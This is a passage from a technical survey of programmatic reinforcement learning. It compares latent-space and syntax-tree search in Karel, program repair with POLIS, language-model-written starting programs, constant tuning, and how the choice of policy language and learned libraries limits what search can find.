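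| OneStroke | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Random sampling solves both StairClimber and Maze, so those tasks can't distinguish the methods. The CEBS column shows that much of LEAPS's trouble lay in its search algorithm. Searching the same kind of latent space, CEBS keeps the best vectors separate and solved five tasks that LEAPS, which averages them, did not. CEBS also did better than HPRL on OneStroke and Seeder, without composing programs as HPRL does.

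On DoorKey and Snake, the latent space itself seems to be the obstacle. Picking up the key in DoorKey earns 0.5, and every latent method stopped there, no better than the random sample. Hill climbing sometimes got through the door. Its final scores seem to come from the same 16 grids that guided the search, so they may be slightly too high, but CEBS had the same advantage.

Hill climbing was also faster. Producing a neighbour took 0.0021 seconds by editing a program's tree and 0.0293 seconds by decoding a latent vector. At those rates, a million neighbours take 35 minutes by editing trees and about eight hours by decoding vectors, plus the time to train the latent space.

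### The same algorithm in both spaces

The methods in the table differ in algorithm as well as search space. For a controlled comparison, Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing in both spaces, with 250 neighbours per round and 10,000 random starting points per task. In the latent space, a neighbour is the program produced by adding noise to the current vector. They measured the convergence rate, the share of climbs that reach at least a given return before getting stuck.

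The rate was never lower in the space of programs than in the learned space, and for many tasks and target returns it was much higher. This held on tasks where the final scores had been equal, and also with 10 or 1,000 neighbours. Starting points don't explain the difference, because the final results barely changed when each method started from the other's kind of program.

Small differences in this rate matter when success is rare. Suppose one climb in 1,000 gets through the door in the first space, and one in 10,000 in the second. After 1,000 climbs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% in the first space and 10% in the second.

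Carvalho and colleagues then checked whether the LEAPS latent space was as smooth as its training intended. They ran programs and their neighbours on random grids and measured the share of each run before their behaviour first differed, the same measure used in LEAPS. Tree edits preserved about as much behaviour as moves in the latent space and needed no training. Very small steps in the latent space preserved more, partly because they often decoded to exactly the same program.

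A neighbouring program that behaves identically to the current one gets a perfect similarity score but doesn't help the search. Moraes and Lelis therefore argue that neighbours should behave differently, the opposite of what LEAPS aims for, and expect a search to need fewer runs if they do.

The convergence rates show that hill climbing gets stuck more often in the latent space, but they don't show why. One plausible reason is that a tree edit changes one part of a program and leaves the rest intact, while noise added to a vector can change any part, including those that already work. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a learned space could help by containing far fewer programs or by making good ones easier to reach, and that current spaces do neither well enough.

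### What a better learned space might change

The controlled test may understate what latent spaces can do, because it used a LEAPS-style space learned from a small random collection of programs. The retrained version of LEAPS shows how much the collection matters, and hill climbing in a space trained on Liu and colleagues' million programs might do better too. Training data may also explain why the gap widened when Carvalho and colleagues made any invalid action end the episode, because the latent space had learned from runs under the old rules.

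The decoder is another weak point because it can fail to reproduce good programs. To test whether the latent space contains good DoorKey programs, Carvalho and colleagues encoded and decoded a program that scored 0.94. The decoded program was missing one of the original's two `while` loops and scored −0.5. Hill climbing from there, with 1,000 neighbours per round, found a program that scored 0.72. So the space does contain programs that get past the door, but none of the 10,000 random starts had led to one.

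Program length is a weaker explanation. *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the four harder tasks as needing programs of 45 to 120 tokens. But hill climbing solved Seeder, one of the four, with a limit of 45 tokens, and CEBS solved it in the latent space with a program of 21.

Vectors do provide a ready-made measure of how different two programs are, which syntax trees lack. Lin and colleagues use this measure to collect a varied set of programs, lowering the score of any candidate whose vector points in nearly the same direction as one already chosen. A neural network then switches between the programs. This method beat LEAPS and HPRL on eight of the ten tasks, but its policy is partly neural, as HPRL's is.

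Shao-Hua Sun, who co-wrote the latent-space papers LEAPS and HPRL, has since turned to searching programs directly. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which Sun also co-wrote, calls hill climbing the state of the art in Karel and uses a language model to write the programs from which the search starts.

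### Writing a program as a series of decisions

A network can also learn how to write programs without placing them in a space. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, treat the writing itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is an unfinished program, and an action applies one grammar rule to one of its gaps. Slightly simplified, a short program takes four states:

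```
statement
while condition: statement
while frontIsClear: statement
while frontIsClear: move
```

The reward is zero until the program is complete, and then it equals the program's return in Karel.

Krishnan and colleagues train a decision transformer, which uses the type of network behind large language models, to write programs. It learns from sequences of states and actions in which each step is labeled with the total reward still to come. Here all the reward arrives at the end, so every step in writing a program has the same label, the finished program's return. After training, a user can ask for a high return, and the network picks the rules that tended to lead to one.

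Krishnan and colleagues trained it on LEAPS's 50,000 programs and compared the best program found with the best one from LEAPS. The maximum return in their test is 1.1.

| Task | LEAPS: return | Transformer: return | LEAPS: programs tried | Transformer: programs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.74 | 1.10 | 298 | 49 |
| Maze | 0.97 | 1.00 | 295 | 63 |
| TopOff | 0.80 | 0.66 | 30,278 | 63 |
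| FourCorners | 0.35 | 0.35 | 9,872 | 55 |
| Harvester | 0.61 | 0.66 | 11,708 | 28 |
| CleanHouse | 0.16 | 0.23 | 3,627 | 59 |

The transformer matched or beat LEAPS on five of the six tasks after trying 28 to 63 programs, but these counts leave out training. Its training labels are returns, and getting a program's return means running it on the task. Labelling all 50,000 programs for one task would take more runs than LEAPS needed on any of the six tasks. The transformer therefore saves runs only if the labels already exist or if it can reuse what it learned on one task for another, which this experiment doesn't test.

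LEAPS is also a weak baseline by 2026. Hill climbing, CEBS and HPRL all solve these six tasks completely, but the comparison includes none of them. The transformer's best CleanHouse program earned only about a fifth of the maximum. A fair test would compare the transformer with hill climbing at both budgets, a few dozen programs and a million.

### Which conclusions hold only for Karel?

Hill climbing's success depends on Karel programs being simple. The only numbers in the language are the counts in `repeat`, from 0 to 19, so random edits can reach every part of a program. The steering rule that NDPS found for the race car has three multipliers, and random edits would rarely find good values for all three at once.

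Hill climbing also depends on a fast simulator. Testing a million programs on 16 grids each takes 16 million episodes, whereas the racing networks in the PROPEL experiments trained for 600 episodes per track. In 600 episodes, hill climbing with 250 neighbours would complete only two rounds, even if it tested each program from a single starting position. A search that learned from earlier programs would be much more likely to be worthwhile there.

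Partial credit also helps hill climbing, because a program that puts a marker in one corner scores higher than one that does nothing, and a climb can start from there. On DoorKey, the agent gets no further reward between picking up the key and reaching the goal. Few climbs succeeded there, and the search relied on many restarts.

The Karel results concern latent spaces that the search can explore only by running decoded programs. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a different method for tasks specified by input-output examples. A neural network also executes the program, so gradients can pass from the output back to the program's representation, and the search can build programs longer than any seen in training. The Karel simulator provides no such gradient for a policy's return, so the failure of LEAPS's space on DoorKey and Snake isn't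 evidence against this kind of search.

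## What does the search cost, and when is it enough to repair a program?

The work of searching for a programmatic policy has up to four parts: training an oracle, generating candidate programs, fitting their constants, and running them in the environment. Methods divide this work so differently that their published totals are hard to compare. Starting from a nearly correct program can make the search much shorter, as long as the program's remaining mistakes can be corrected one at a time.

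### Where the time goes

Training an oracle can take far more experience than the search it guides. Larsen and Schmidt (2022), in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search*, turned a network that swings up a pendulum into a short program. The network trained for 5 million steps, equivalent to 25,000 episodes. The search then needed about 13 more episodes because, like NDPS, it compared the candidate programs' actions with the network's recorded actions.

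Making a new candidate program by editing a syntax tree takes almost no time, but having a language model write one is much slower. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs to control a simulated steel rolling mill. Each iteration produced a program and tested it on eight rolling jobs. The 730 iterations took about 27 hours, or roughly two minutes each. Simulating a job takes well under a second, so nearly all of that time went to the language model.

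Fitting constants can multiply the number of runs. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) try 100 settings of the constants for every program. For their walking robots, a score is the average of ten episodes, so tuning one program takes 1,000 episodes if every trial uses all ten.

Running the candidate programs takes most of the computation in Karel. Liu and colleagues' LLM-GS, which starts its search from programs written by a language model, runs each program from 32 starting positions, so its limit of a million programs allows 32 million episodes. A filter can reduce the number of runs. *Can You Improve My Code?* (Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, 2023) introduced POLIS, a repair method that first compares each candidate's actions with a trained network's in 400 recorded situations.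 Only the 20 candidates that agree with the network most often are then run in the game.

| Method and task | Training the oracle | Search |
|---|---|---|
| NDPS, car racing | one network per track | up to 12 hours |
| Iterative local search, pendulum | 5 million steps | about 13 episodes for a short program, 117 for a long one |
| POLIS, Lunar Lander and Highway | 2,000 episodes per restart | up to 20 candidates per line play the game; 5 restarts |
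| Hill climbing, Karel | none | up to 1 million programs, 32 episodes each |
| LLM-GS, DoorKey in Karel | none | about 500,000 programs, 32 episodes each |
| Language model with numerical tuning, robot control | none | 2 to 10 hours; 100 trials per program |
| Language model, steel rolling | none | 730 iterations, 8 episodes each; about 27 hours |

The units can't be converted into one another. Hours depend on the hardware, which for Bosio and colleagues was two graphics cards and a 64-core processor. A "program" requires 32 short episodes on a grid in one row and perhaps 1,000 episodes of simulated walking in another. The "none" entries for language models leave out the computation that others had already used to train those models.

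### Repairing a program line by line

Repair is a search that begins with a program that is already nearly right. Abdollahi and colleagues got their starting programs from 27 people, mostly university students, who had up to an hour and earned more for higher scores. Twelve wrote programs for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently without wasting fuel. The other fifteen wrote programs for Highway, in which a car must drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. POLIS then worked on each program as follows:

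1. Hold every line but one fixed, and enumerate replacements for that line, smallest first.
2. Fit the constants of each replacement with Bayesian optimization, so that the program agrees with the network as often as possible.
3. Let the 20 programs that agree most often play the game, and keep the best.
4. Go on to the next line, and repeat until a pass through the whole program brings no improvement.
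5. Train a new network, which supplies different examples, and start again.

| | Lunar Lander | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Median score before repair | −114.7 | 12.7 |
| Median score after repair | 67.0 | 35.4 |
| Best score before repair | 52.8 | 35.7 |
| Best score after repair | 252.9 | 40.2 |

The average score rose for all 27 programs. One Highway program was supposed to slow the car down behind another car in the same lane. Its test required two positions to be equal and also to differ by more than 200, so the car never slowed down. POLIS raised the program's score from 6.8 to 39.0, but it changed more than the faulty test. The new program slows down while changing lanes, and changes lanes when the nearest car is in the same lane.

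Highway programs needed between two and nine edits on average. In Lunar Lander, POLIS often made about as many edits as the program had lines, and it made 29 to one 22-line program. Making that many edits is more like rewriting a program within its original layout than repairing it. POLIS made only about one edit each to two other Lunar Lander programs, which both started at −125.12 and gained less than three points. Abdollahi and colleagues suspect that such programs need changes to several lines at once.

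### A lander that gets stuck

An invented lander shows how single edits can stop helping. It falls from rest at a height of 100 metres, and gravity adds 2 metres per second to its speed every second. The engine's thrust, in the same units, pushes against gravity. This controller switches the engine on too late:

```
if height < 25:
    thrust = 4
else:
    thrust = 0
```

A soft landing scores 100 minus the fuel used, which is the thrust multiplied by the burn time in seconds. A crash scores minus the landing speed, and a lander that never comes down scores −100. If the engine switches on at height H with thrust T, the landing speed v follows from

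```
v²  =  400 − 2 · T · H
```

A soft landing therefore needs T × H = 200. If the product is larger, the lander stops in mid-air and goes back up. The search can change the height to 20, 25 or 50, change the thrust to 4 or 10, or swap `<` for `>`.

| Program | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Start: `height < 25`, thrust 4** | crashes at 14.1 m/s | −14.1 |
| `height < 20`, thrust 4 | crashes at 15.5 m/s | −15.5 |
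| `height < 25`, thrust 10 | stops at 6 metres and rises | −100 |
| `height > 25`, thrust 4 | rises from the start | −100 |
| `height < 50`, thrust 4 | lands softly, using 28.3 of fuel | 71.7 |
| **Next round: from `height < 50`, thrust 4** | | 71.7 |
| `height < 25`, thrust 4 | crashes at 14.1 m/s | −14.1 |
| `height < 20`, thrust 4 | crashes at 15.5 m/s | −15.5 |
| `height < 50`, thrust 10 | stops at 37.5 metres and rises | −100 |
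| `height > 50`, thrust 4 | rises from the start | −100 |
| **Two edits at once: `height < 20`, thrust 10** | lands softly, using 22.4 of fuel | 77.6 |

The search fixes the crash with one edit and then gets stuck. A shorter, stronger burn would save fuel, but it takes two edits, and either one alone ruins the landing. If the search had started with `height < 20` and thrust 4, it would have found the best program in one step, even though that starting program scores worse than the one in the table.

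Trying two edits at once gets out of this trap, but it greatly increases the number of candidates. A 30-line program with a thousand possible replacements for each line has 30,000 single edits and 435 million pairs. Restarting from a different program takes much less computation, and so does adjusting both numbers together with an optimizer.

Changing the score can also help. Abdollahi and colleagues tried POLIS on a program from the programming forum Stack Overflow that was meant to compute running totals, turning 4, 3, 6 into 4, 7, 13, but had two wrong lines. If the list of totals starts as zeros, the program returns 7, 9, 0, and correcting the addition changes this to 4, 7, 0. Both lists are wrong, so a score that counts correct lists doesn't improve after the first repair, and POLIS failed with that score. But the total error across the three numbers falls from 18 to 13, and POLIS fixed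 both lines when it used total error as the score.

### Repair between rounds of training

A repaired program can also be the starting point for training a network. *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh, 2018) proposed a loop called MORL, which turns a network into a program, repairs the program, trains a network to imitate the repaired program, improves that network by policy gradient, and repeats.

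They tested parts of the loop on the 200-step version of CartPole, using a decision tree as the program and repairing it by hand. The first repair made the cart move in the direction the pole was leaning.

| | Faulty tree | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 9.28 | 104.0 | 200.0 |
| Network trained to imitate it | 10.64 | 66 | 185 |
| Network after brief further training | 38.65 | 79.03 | 176.8 |

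Repairing the program gave the network a much better start. Bhupatiraju and colleagues report that training from the faulty policy took about ten times as long to approach the best score. But the twice-repaired program already had the maximum score, so turning it back into a network only lost points. A person who understood the task made the repairs, so the experiment shows how much a good correction helps, but not whether a search could find it.

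Larsen and Schmidt automated the edits and left out the step of going back to a network. Their method records five episodes of the oracle, then repeatedly edits the program to imitate it better. After each round, it uses DAgger to add data from two episodes of the current program. An edit can replace any part of the program with a small new expression, which can contain the old part. This lets a program grow over several rounds without a deep search in any of them. In a separate test on input-output examples, a single round that searched one level deeper tested about as many programs as 20 ordinary rounds.

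After four rounds, the method had a program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. In ordinary notation it is

```
torque = sin(angle) * cos(exp(sign(speed - 1 + exp(cos(angle))^2)))
```

`sign` returns only 1 or −1, so everything after `sin(angle)` comes to either −0.91 or 0.93. The program therefore works like an `if` statement that chooses between two multipliers. The search had a short list of fixed constants and no optimizer to set new ones, so it built the multipliers out of functions.

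By round 56 the program had grown to 121 tokens. It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better. Unlike NDPS, the method does not check the return to decide when to stop.

### Letting a language model write the first draft

Liu and colleagues start hill climbing in Karel from programs by GPT-4, which receives a description of the task and the robot's commands. GPT-4 writes each program in restricted Python as well as in Karel's language, because it makes fewer grammatical errors that way. One of its drafts for DoorKey was

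```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
pickMarker
turnLeft
while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
putMarker
```

The draft has one loop for finding the key and another for finding the goal. It navigates poorly because a robot that turns left only at walls tends to circle the edge of the room. The search from such drafts starts at a return of about 0.5, where most of the other methods get stuck. But these drafts already include the second stage, finding the goal, and edits to the loops can improve the robot's route. LLM-GS converged within about 500,000 programs, while the other methods had not converged after a million.

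Liu and colleagues also varied the starting programs and the search separately. With the same search algorithm, starting from GPT-4's programs worked much better on DoorKey than starting from random ones. When the search started from GPT-4's programs, testing 2,048 neighbours per round worked best on DoorKey, and testing 32 worked best on CleanHouse. LLM-GS therefore begins with 32 and gradually raises the number to 2,048.

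The benefit of LLM-GS depended on the task. On StairClimber, FourCorners and TopOff, GPT-4 wrote perfect programs before any search. On Harvester and CleanHouse, LLM-GS was not significantly better than plain hill climbing by the end of the search. When GPT-4 revised its own DoorKey programs, they improved little after the second round. That model dates from April 2024, and current models may be much better at revision.

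### Leaving the numbers to an optimizer

A language model may generate a program with a sensible structure but poor constants, and a search that scores the two together will discard the structure. Bosio and colleagues replace every number in a generated program with a blank, and an evolutionary optimizer fills the blanks by making small random changes and keeping those that raise the reward. They put the best programs into the next prompt, counting programs that differ only in their numbers as one so that the prompt doesn't fill with near-copies.

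With the same time limit for both versions, tuning raised the reward on all five tasks:

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159.1 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1 robot, walking backward | 33.8 | 152.5 |

The time limit makes this a fair comparison in hours, because the processor tunes one batch of programs while the graphics cards generate the next. Bosio and colleagues also report reaching a given reward in less than a tenth as many search steps. But each step with tuning includes 100 trials, so the number of simulator runs may not have fallen.

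Tuning can also effectively change a program's structure. The published ball-in-cup program has two `if` statements, each testing whether a distance is greater than a negative number. Distances are never negative, so both tests always pass and the program always follows the same path.

### Refine one program or draft another?

A search with a fixed number of calls to a language model can generate many independent drafts or keep refining one. Siboni and colleagues used their 52 runs to estimate the best reward from different ways of dividing a budget. With a budget of 40 iterations, independent drafts reached an estimated 36.4, below the 41.0 of a simple hand-written controller, and the best mixture of run lengths reached 45.4. Runs of 10 to 20 iterations did about as well as that mixture, but runs of 30 did worse.

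The programs' performance therefore came mostly from refinement, but it also depended on luck with the draft. In a further test with 15 runs of different lengths, the best program came from a later revision in 14. In the other run, no revision beat the first working program, which scored 50.0.

Giving later runs access to the three best programs so far had mixed results. The median run's score rose from 34.4 to 43.2, but the best program's score fell from 51.6 to 48.3. The drop may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single set of 15 runs, or later runs may have stayed too close to the earlier programs. All these results come from one task, and almost all from one language model.

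### When the start matters more than the search

A good starting program helps most when the score gives no credit for building a missing part. This is the case for the second stage of DoorKey, and GPT-4's draft already has most of that stage. Harvester gives partial credit, and Carvalho and colleagues needed no such starting program there. The value of a starting program depends on whether a series of edits, each raising the score, leads from it to a good program, and its own score is a poor measure of that.

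A better search matters more when the program's structure is right but its numbers are wrong, as with the walking robots, or when several lines have to change together. Combining a better starting program with a better search can also help, as on DoorKey, where neighbourhood size still affected the results after GPT-4 had supplied the structure.

This choice also depends on how many episodes are practical to run. Even with GPT-4's help, the search on DoorKey took about 16 million episodes. On a physical robot, the first program would have to be within a few edits of a good one, as the Highway programs were. Even on Highway, POLIS had to test up to 20 candidates in the game for every line it tried to improve.

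## What does the choice of language decide?

A policy language limits how good a program the search can find. It also determines how long that program has to be and how many useless programs the language also allows. The designer therefore makes some of the most important decisions before the search begins. The clearest evidence comes from Gumin and colleagues, who searched for programs in a single language for 14 games. Their programs beat neural networks in most of the games, but in one they scored less than a sixth as much as the network because of limits in the language. Some methods build up the language from solved tasks, which can shorten programs but can't remove that kind of limit.

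### The same behaviour in different languages

Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*, ask whether a language contains an optimal policy for every environment of a given type, and how long that policy has to be. In their environments, a flat map is divided into regions that each allow only certain directions of movement, and the agent has to reach a target region. The simplest language assigns one direction to each region. This is enough for a map where the agent spirals in towards the target, but not for one where the shortest path crosses the same triangular region twice, first to the right and later to the left. No search could find that path, because no program in the language describes it. Their own language adds loops that follow a set of rules until the agent reaches a given edge, so the rule for a region can change along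 the way. They prove that this language always contains an optimal policy, and they bound that policy's length.

Length can vary enormously between languages. Suppose a robot has three distance sensors, pointing left, ahead and right, and should go wherever there is most room. With ordinary `if` statements, the program is

```
if left > ahead:
    if left > right: go_left
    else: go_right
else:
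    if ahead > right: go_ahead
    else: go_right
```

That is 19 tokens, leaving out punctuation. In the language of Gumin and colleagues, the program has four:

```
(go (maxDirection (raydist #0)))
```

`raydist` returns how far a ray travels before it hits something. `maxDirection` tries different directions in place of `#0` and returns the one with the highest value. With eight sensors instead of three, the first program would need 127 comparisons and 763 tokens, while the second would stay the same.

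The language of π-PRL and DiPRL can't express this behaviour exactly, even for three sensors. Its tests can compare weighted sums of readings, but the first branch of every `if` must be an action, so each test must select situations that all require the same action. Near the point where the three readings are equal, the straight boundary of any such test leaves at least two different correct actions on each side.

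Program length matters to the search because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with it. As a rough count, ignoring grammar, a language with 20 words allows 20ⁿ programs of n tokens. Adding a 21st word raises the number of ten-token programs by 63%, which makes the search harder for every task that doesn't need the word. But if the new word shortens the desired program from ten tokens to nine, there are 21⁹ candidates of that length instead of 20¹⁰, about a thirteenth as many.

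### Four designs

| Language | Control flow | Built-in knowledge | Perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID switching (NDPS) | nested `if` statements | PID controllers with fixed targets | 29 car sensors, with recent readings |
| Karel | sequences, `if`, `while`, `repeat` | actions that move exactly one cell or turn 90 degrees | yes-or-no tests for walls and markers nearby |
| If-else with linear tests (DiPRL) | a chain of `if` statements | little, except ready-made skills in some robot tasks | all the numbers in the current state |
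| Continuous games (Gumin and colleagues) | `if` statements and a choice of the best direction | steering towards objects, and the objects that matter in each game | ray distances, and directions and distances to objects |

These languages put the difficulty in different places. With linear tests, a very simple structure can be enough if the constants are right. Hu and colleagues give this DiPRL program for CartPole, which reaches the maximum score of 500:

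```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*spin > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

Gradient descent can set those five constants, but a method that lists programs one by one would struggle to. The continuous-game language instead contains a single number, 2.5, which programs can double or multiply, so programs differ almost entirely in structure. That suits enumeration, but it rules out behaviours that need a precise threshold or distance. Gumin and colleagues call this their system's main limitation.

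### Fourteen games with one set of controls

The benchmark's games include chasing, hiding, mowing a lawn, getting around obstacles, dodgeball and football. They all run in continuous space and share the same controls. At each step, the character chooses a direction to turn towards, whether to move forward, and whether to press a "use" button, which might throw a ball in one game and operate a switch in another. Characters turn at a limited speed.

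Each game generates its levels at random, and a program's score is its worst result on 5 to 50 of them. Using the worst result also saves time, because testing can stop once a program does worse on one level than the best score so far. On average, a program needed only 1.07 runs.

In the Pathfinding game, the character has no map and no memory. One program that the search found goes straight to the goal when the way looks clear. Otherwise it uses `maxDirection` to choose the direction with the highest product of three values, which include the length of the ray and how closely the direction lines up with the goal. Here is an invented example with just those two:

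| Direction | Ray length | Alignment with goal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight at the goal | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 45 degrees to the right | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 90 degrees to the right | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The character goes around the wall without planning a route. Gumin and colleagues saw the program escape from narrow dead ends, but they warn that it may fail in wide ones and in mazes that require a detour away from the goal.

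### Banning redundant programs

Gumin and colleagues wrote dozens of rules, called antipatterns, for which expressions the enumerator should discard. Many remove only redundant expressions, such as `not (not A)`, which is the same as `A`, or the direction that lines up best with V, which is V itself. The enumerator also skips any test of a condition inside a branch that runs only when that condition is true. A few rules remove expressions that have no exact equivalent. For example, programs can't measure the distance from an object that a character is holding, because the distance from the character is usually close enough.

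The toy grammar from earlier, in which an expression is either x or f(E, E), shows how much a single ban can do. With a ban on every f whose second argument is another f, the second argument can only be x, so the earlier count, N(d) = 1 + N(d − 1)², becomes

```
N(d)  =  1 + N(d − 1) · 1  =  d + 1
```

The remaining expressions are x, f(x, x), f(f(x, x), x) and so on, with one more at each depth. Up to depth 5 there are 6 of them instead of 458,330.

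Whether this ban limits what programs can compute depends on f. If f is addition, x + (x + x) equals (x + x) + x, so every banned expression has a permitted equivalent. If f is subtraction, the permitted expressions give x, 0, −x, −2x and so on, but never 2x, which requires a banned expression such as x − ((x − x) − x). A designer who writes such rules by hand has to know whether each banned expression has a permitted equivalent.

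### Combining a coding agent with enumeration

Gumin and colleagues compared plain enumeration with a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which wrote and tested whole programs. They also combined the two in a method called agentic sketching:

1. The agent writes a program with one gap in it. It sets a maximum size for the missing part and can add bans that make sense only there.
2. The enumerator fills the gap with every permitted expression up to that size, and plays the game with each completed program.
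3. The agent receives the best expressions of each size, with their scores.
4. The agent then changes the program around the gap, raises the size limit, adds bans or tries a different structure.

Each method had 20 minutes per game. The scores below are averages over the games, relative to enumeration.

| Method | Normalized score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 |
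| Enumeration | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

Enumeration beat the coding agent without using a language model. In a game where pressing a button produces cheese, enumeration found a program that circles the button until there is plenty of cheese, then collects it. The agent missed this strategy, and when Gumin and colleagues asked it why, its answer mostly cited a narrow view of the task and too little exploration. This result depends on the language, because two million programs would cover very little of what the agent could write in Python.

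Agentic sketching tested fewer than a tenth as many programs as enumeration, because it spent 91% of its time waiting for the language model. However, it could work on much larger programs. Its sketches reached size 111, while plain enumeration never got beyond expressions of size 30. The agent's own bans raised the score in eight games and left it unchanged in the other six.

### Where the language sets the ceiling

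Gumin and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows results for half of the games. Scores are for the worst level, except in the last column.

| Game | Enumeration | Agentic sketching | PPO | PPO, average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ButtonCats | 21 | 24 | 157 | 172.0 |
| Chase | 6 | 8 | 35 | 62.0 |
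| Lawnmower | 57 | 60 | 66 | 90.6 |
| Hide | 1,747 | 1,858 | 581 | 1,481.4 |
| Dodgeball | 12 | 9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Pathfinding | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| MouseCats | 1,088 | 1,572 | 595 | 3,031.4 |

PPO had the higher normalized score over all 14 games, mainly because of ButtonCats and Chase. In ButtonCats, the network learned to circle the button and press it rapidly. The search found programs that use the same trick, but their language doesn't let them press as often, probably because its grammar makes each action either a movement or a press. The game's controls allow both in the same step. More search time would not help, so someone would have to change the language.

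Agentic sketching did better than PPO in ten of the games, and the two tied in football. In Dodgeball, the character has to pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before it earns any reward, and a network that starts with random actions rarely does all three. Programs have an advantage here because the language they are written in includes terms for the ball and the target.

Scoring by the worst level favours the programs, since the search selected them by that score, while PPO trains for average reward. In six of the ten games, including Hide, Dodgeball and Pathfinding, this doesn't affect the comparison, because the program's worst score is higher than the network's average. In the other four, such as MouseCats, the network might have had the higher average, but Gumin and colleagues don't report average scores for the programs.

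The training budgets are also hard to compare. PPO trained for 100 million frames per game, which took 140 minutes on average, seven times as long as the searches. But enumeration used far more simulated experience. Two million programs, each playing for a full minute at 60 frames per second, would use more than 7 billion frames. The searches were still faster because running a short program takes much less computation than training a network.

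### Has the designer already solved the task?

One could object that the search only finishes what the designer started. The racing sketch contained PID controllers, and without the sketch, NDPS never completed a lap. This objection is weaker for Gumin and colleagues' language, because it has to work for 14 different games and contains no route planner. It still gets help from perceptions specific to each game, such as whether the character is the attacker. Rajabpour and colleagues see this kind of help as a legitimate advantage of programs. They suggest, for instance, that adding a test for whether the agent is close to an object could make learning more efficient.

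As with the race cars, a high score depends on both the search and the designer's knowledge. One way to reduce the designer's contribution is to have the system invent its own vocabulary.

### Growing the language from solved tasks

Library learning turns code fragments that recur in successful programs into new functions. Suppose a fragment of 12 tokens appears in five programs. Writing it out each time takes 60 tokens, but defining it once and calling it by a one-token name takes 17. Later programs can use the new function too, so the search may be able to solve harder tasks. The best-known system of this kind is DreamCoder, whose learned library contributed substantially to its performance on unseen problems (*DreamCoder*, 2020).

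Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, used DreamCoder to imitate trained neural agents. One program that reproduced 24 steps of a maze agent took 13 lines when written out in full, but only a single call to a function in the learned library. They imitated only stretches of up to about 50 steps, while complete runs could last 1,000. When a language model wrote the programs, adding a library made the results worse in two small arcade games. In one of them, the model used library functions even where the language's original functions would have given a simpler program.

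Moraes and Lelis tested whether a library speeds up a reward-based search for a policy in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. They searched for a policy on one map, cut all the programs encountered into fragments, and kept one fragment for each distinct behaviour in 400 recorded situations. On six other maps, hill climbing then made most of its edits by inserting fragments from this library instead of random code. With the same number of practice games, it found much stronger policies on five of the maps, even compared with a search that started from the best program for the first map. On the sixth, a simple policy was already very strong. About 19% of ordinary edits left a program's behaviour unchanged, compared with 1% of edits that used the library.

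The quality of the fragments matters. In *InnateCoder*, Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025) built their library of fragments from about a hundred programs that a language model wrote before the search began. Those programs played badly, but their fragments made the search much more efficient in MicroRTS and Karel. In MicroRTS, fragments from random programs, or from the best programs of earlier searches on the same task, did worse than no library. In one test, performance improved as the library grew to 5,000 fragments and then levelled off.

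A library can't extend what the language can express, because every new function is shorthand for code in the original language. The MicroRTS language covers broad strategy, such as which units to train, but can't describe the fine control of units in combat. Moraes and Lelis's programs had a winning rate of only 41% against a neural agent on the smallest map, where such control matters, but won every match on the largest map.

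A language can also be made smaller. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) addresses the problem of finding a language in which every training task has a solution. The result may be less expressive than the starting language. Gumin and colleagues' bans also reduce expressiveness, but they had to write the bans by hand.

Library learning also needs a supply of solved tasks. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, have a team of language-model agents set practice tasks for a simulated robot, write programs to solve them, and save the parts that work. The agents prefer tasks that combine objects and skills in new ways and are neither too easy nor too hard. If r is the average success rate of the skills that a task needs, its difficulty score is

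```
4 · r · (1 − r)
```

This value is 1 when the skills work half the time and 0.36 when they work 90% of the time. The library also hides skills that fail repeatedly, which should help keep useless functions out of the search.

The system solved 43.8% of the tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a set of robot manipulation tests, compared with 23.2% for an earlier coding agent. Some of that gain may come from the team of agents, which also checks and corrects its programs during the test. A better test of the library is to give it alone to the earlier agent, which raised that agent's success rate by 8.9 percentage points in a different simulator. The agents still built every skill they learned from a set of perception and control functions they had at the start.

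## How can a program learn behaviour that repeats for longer than it was trained?

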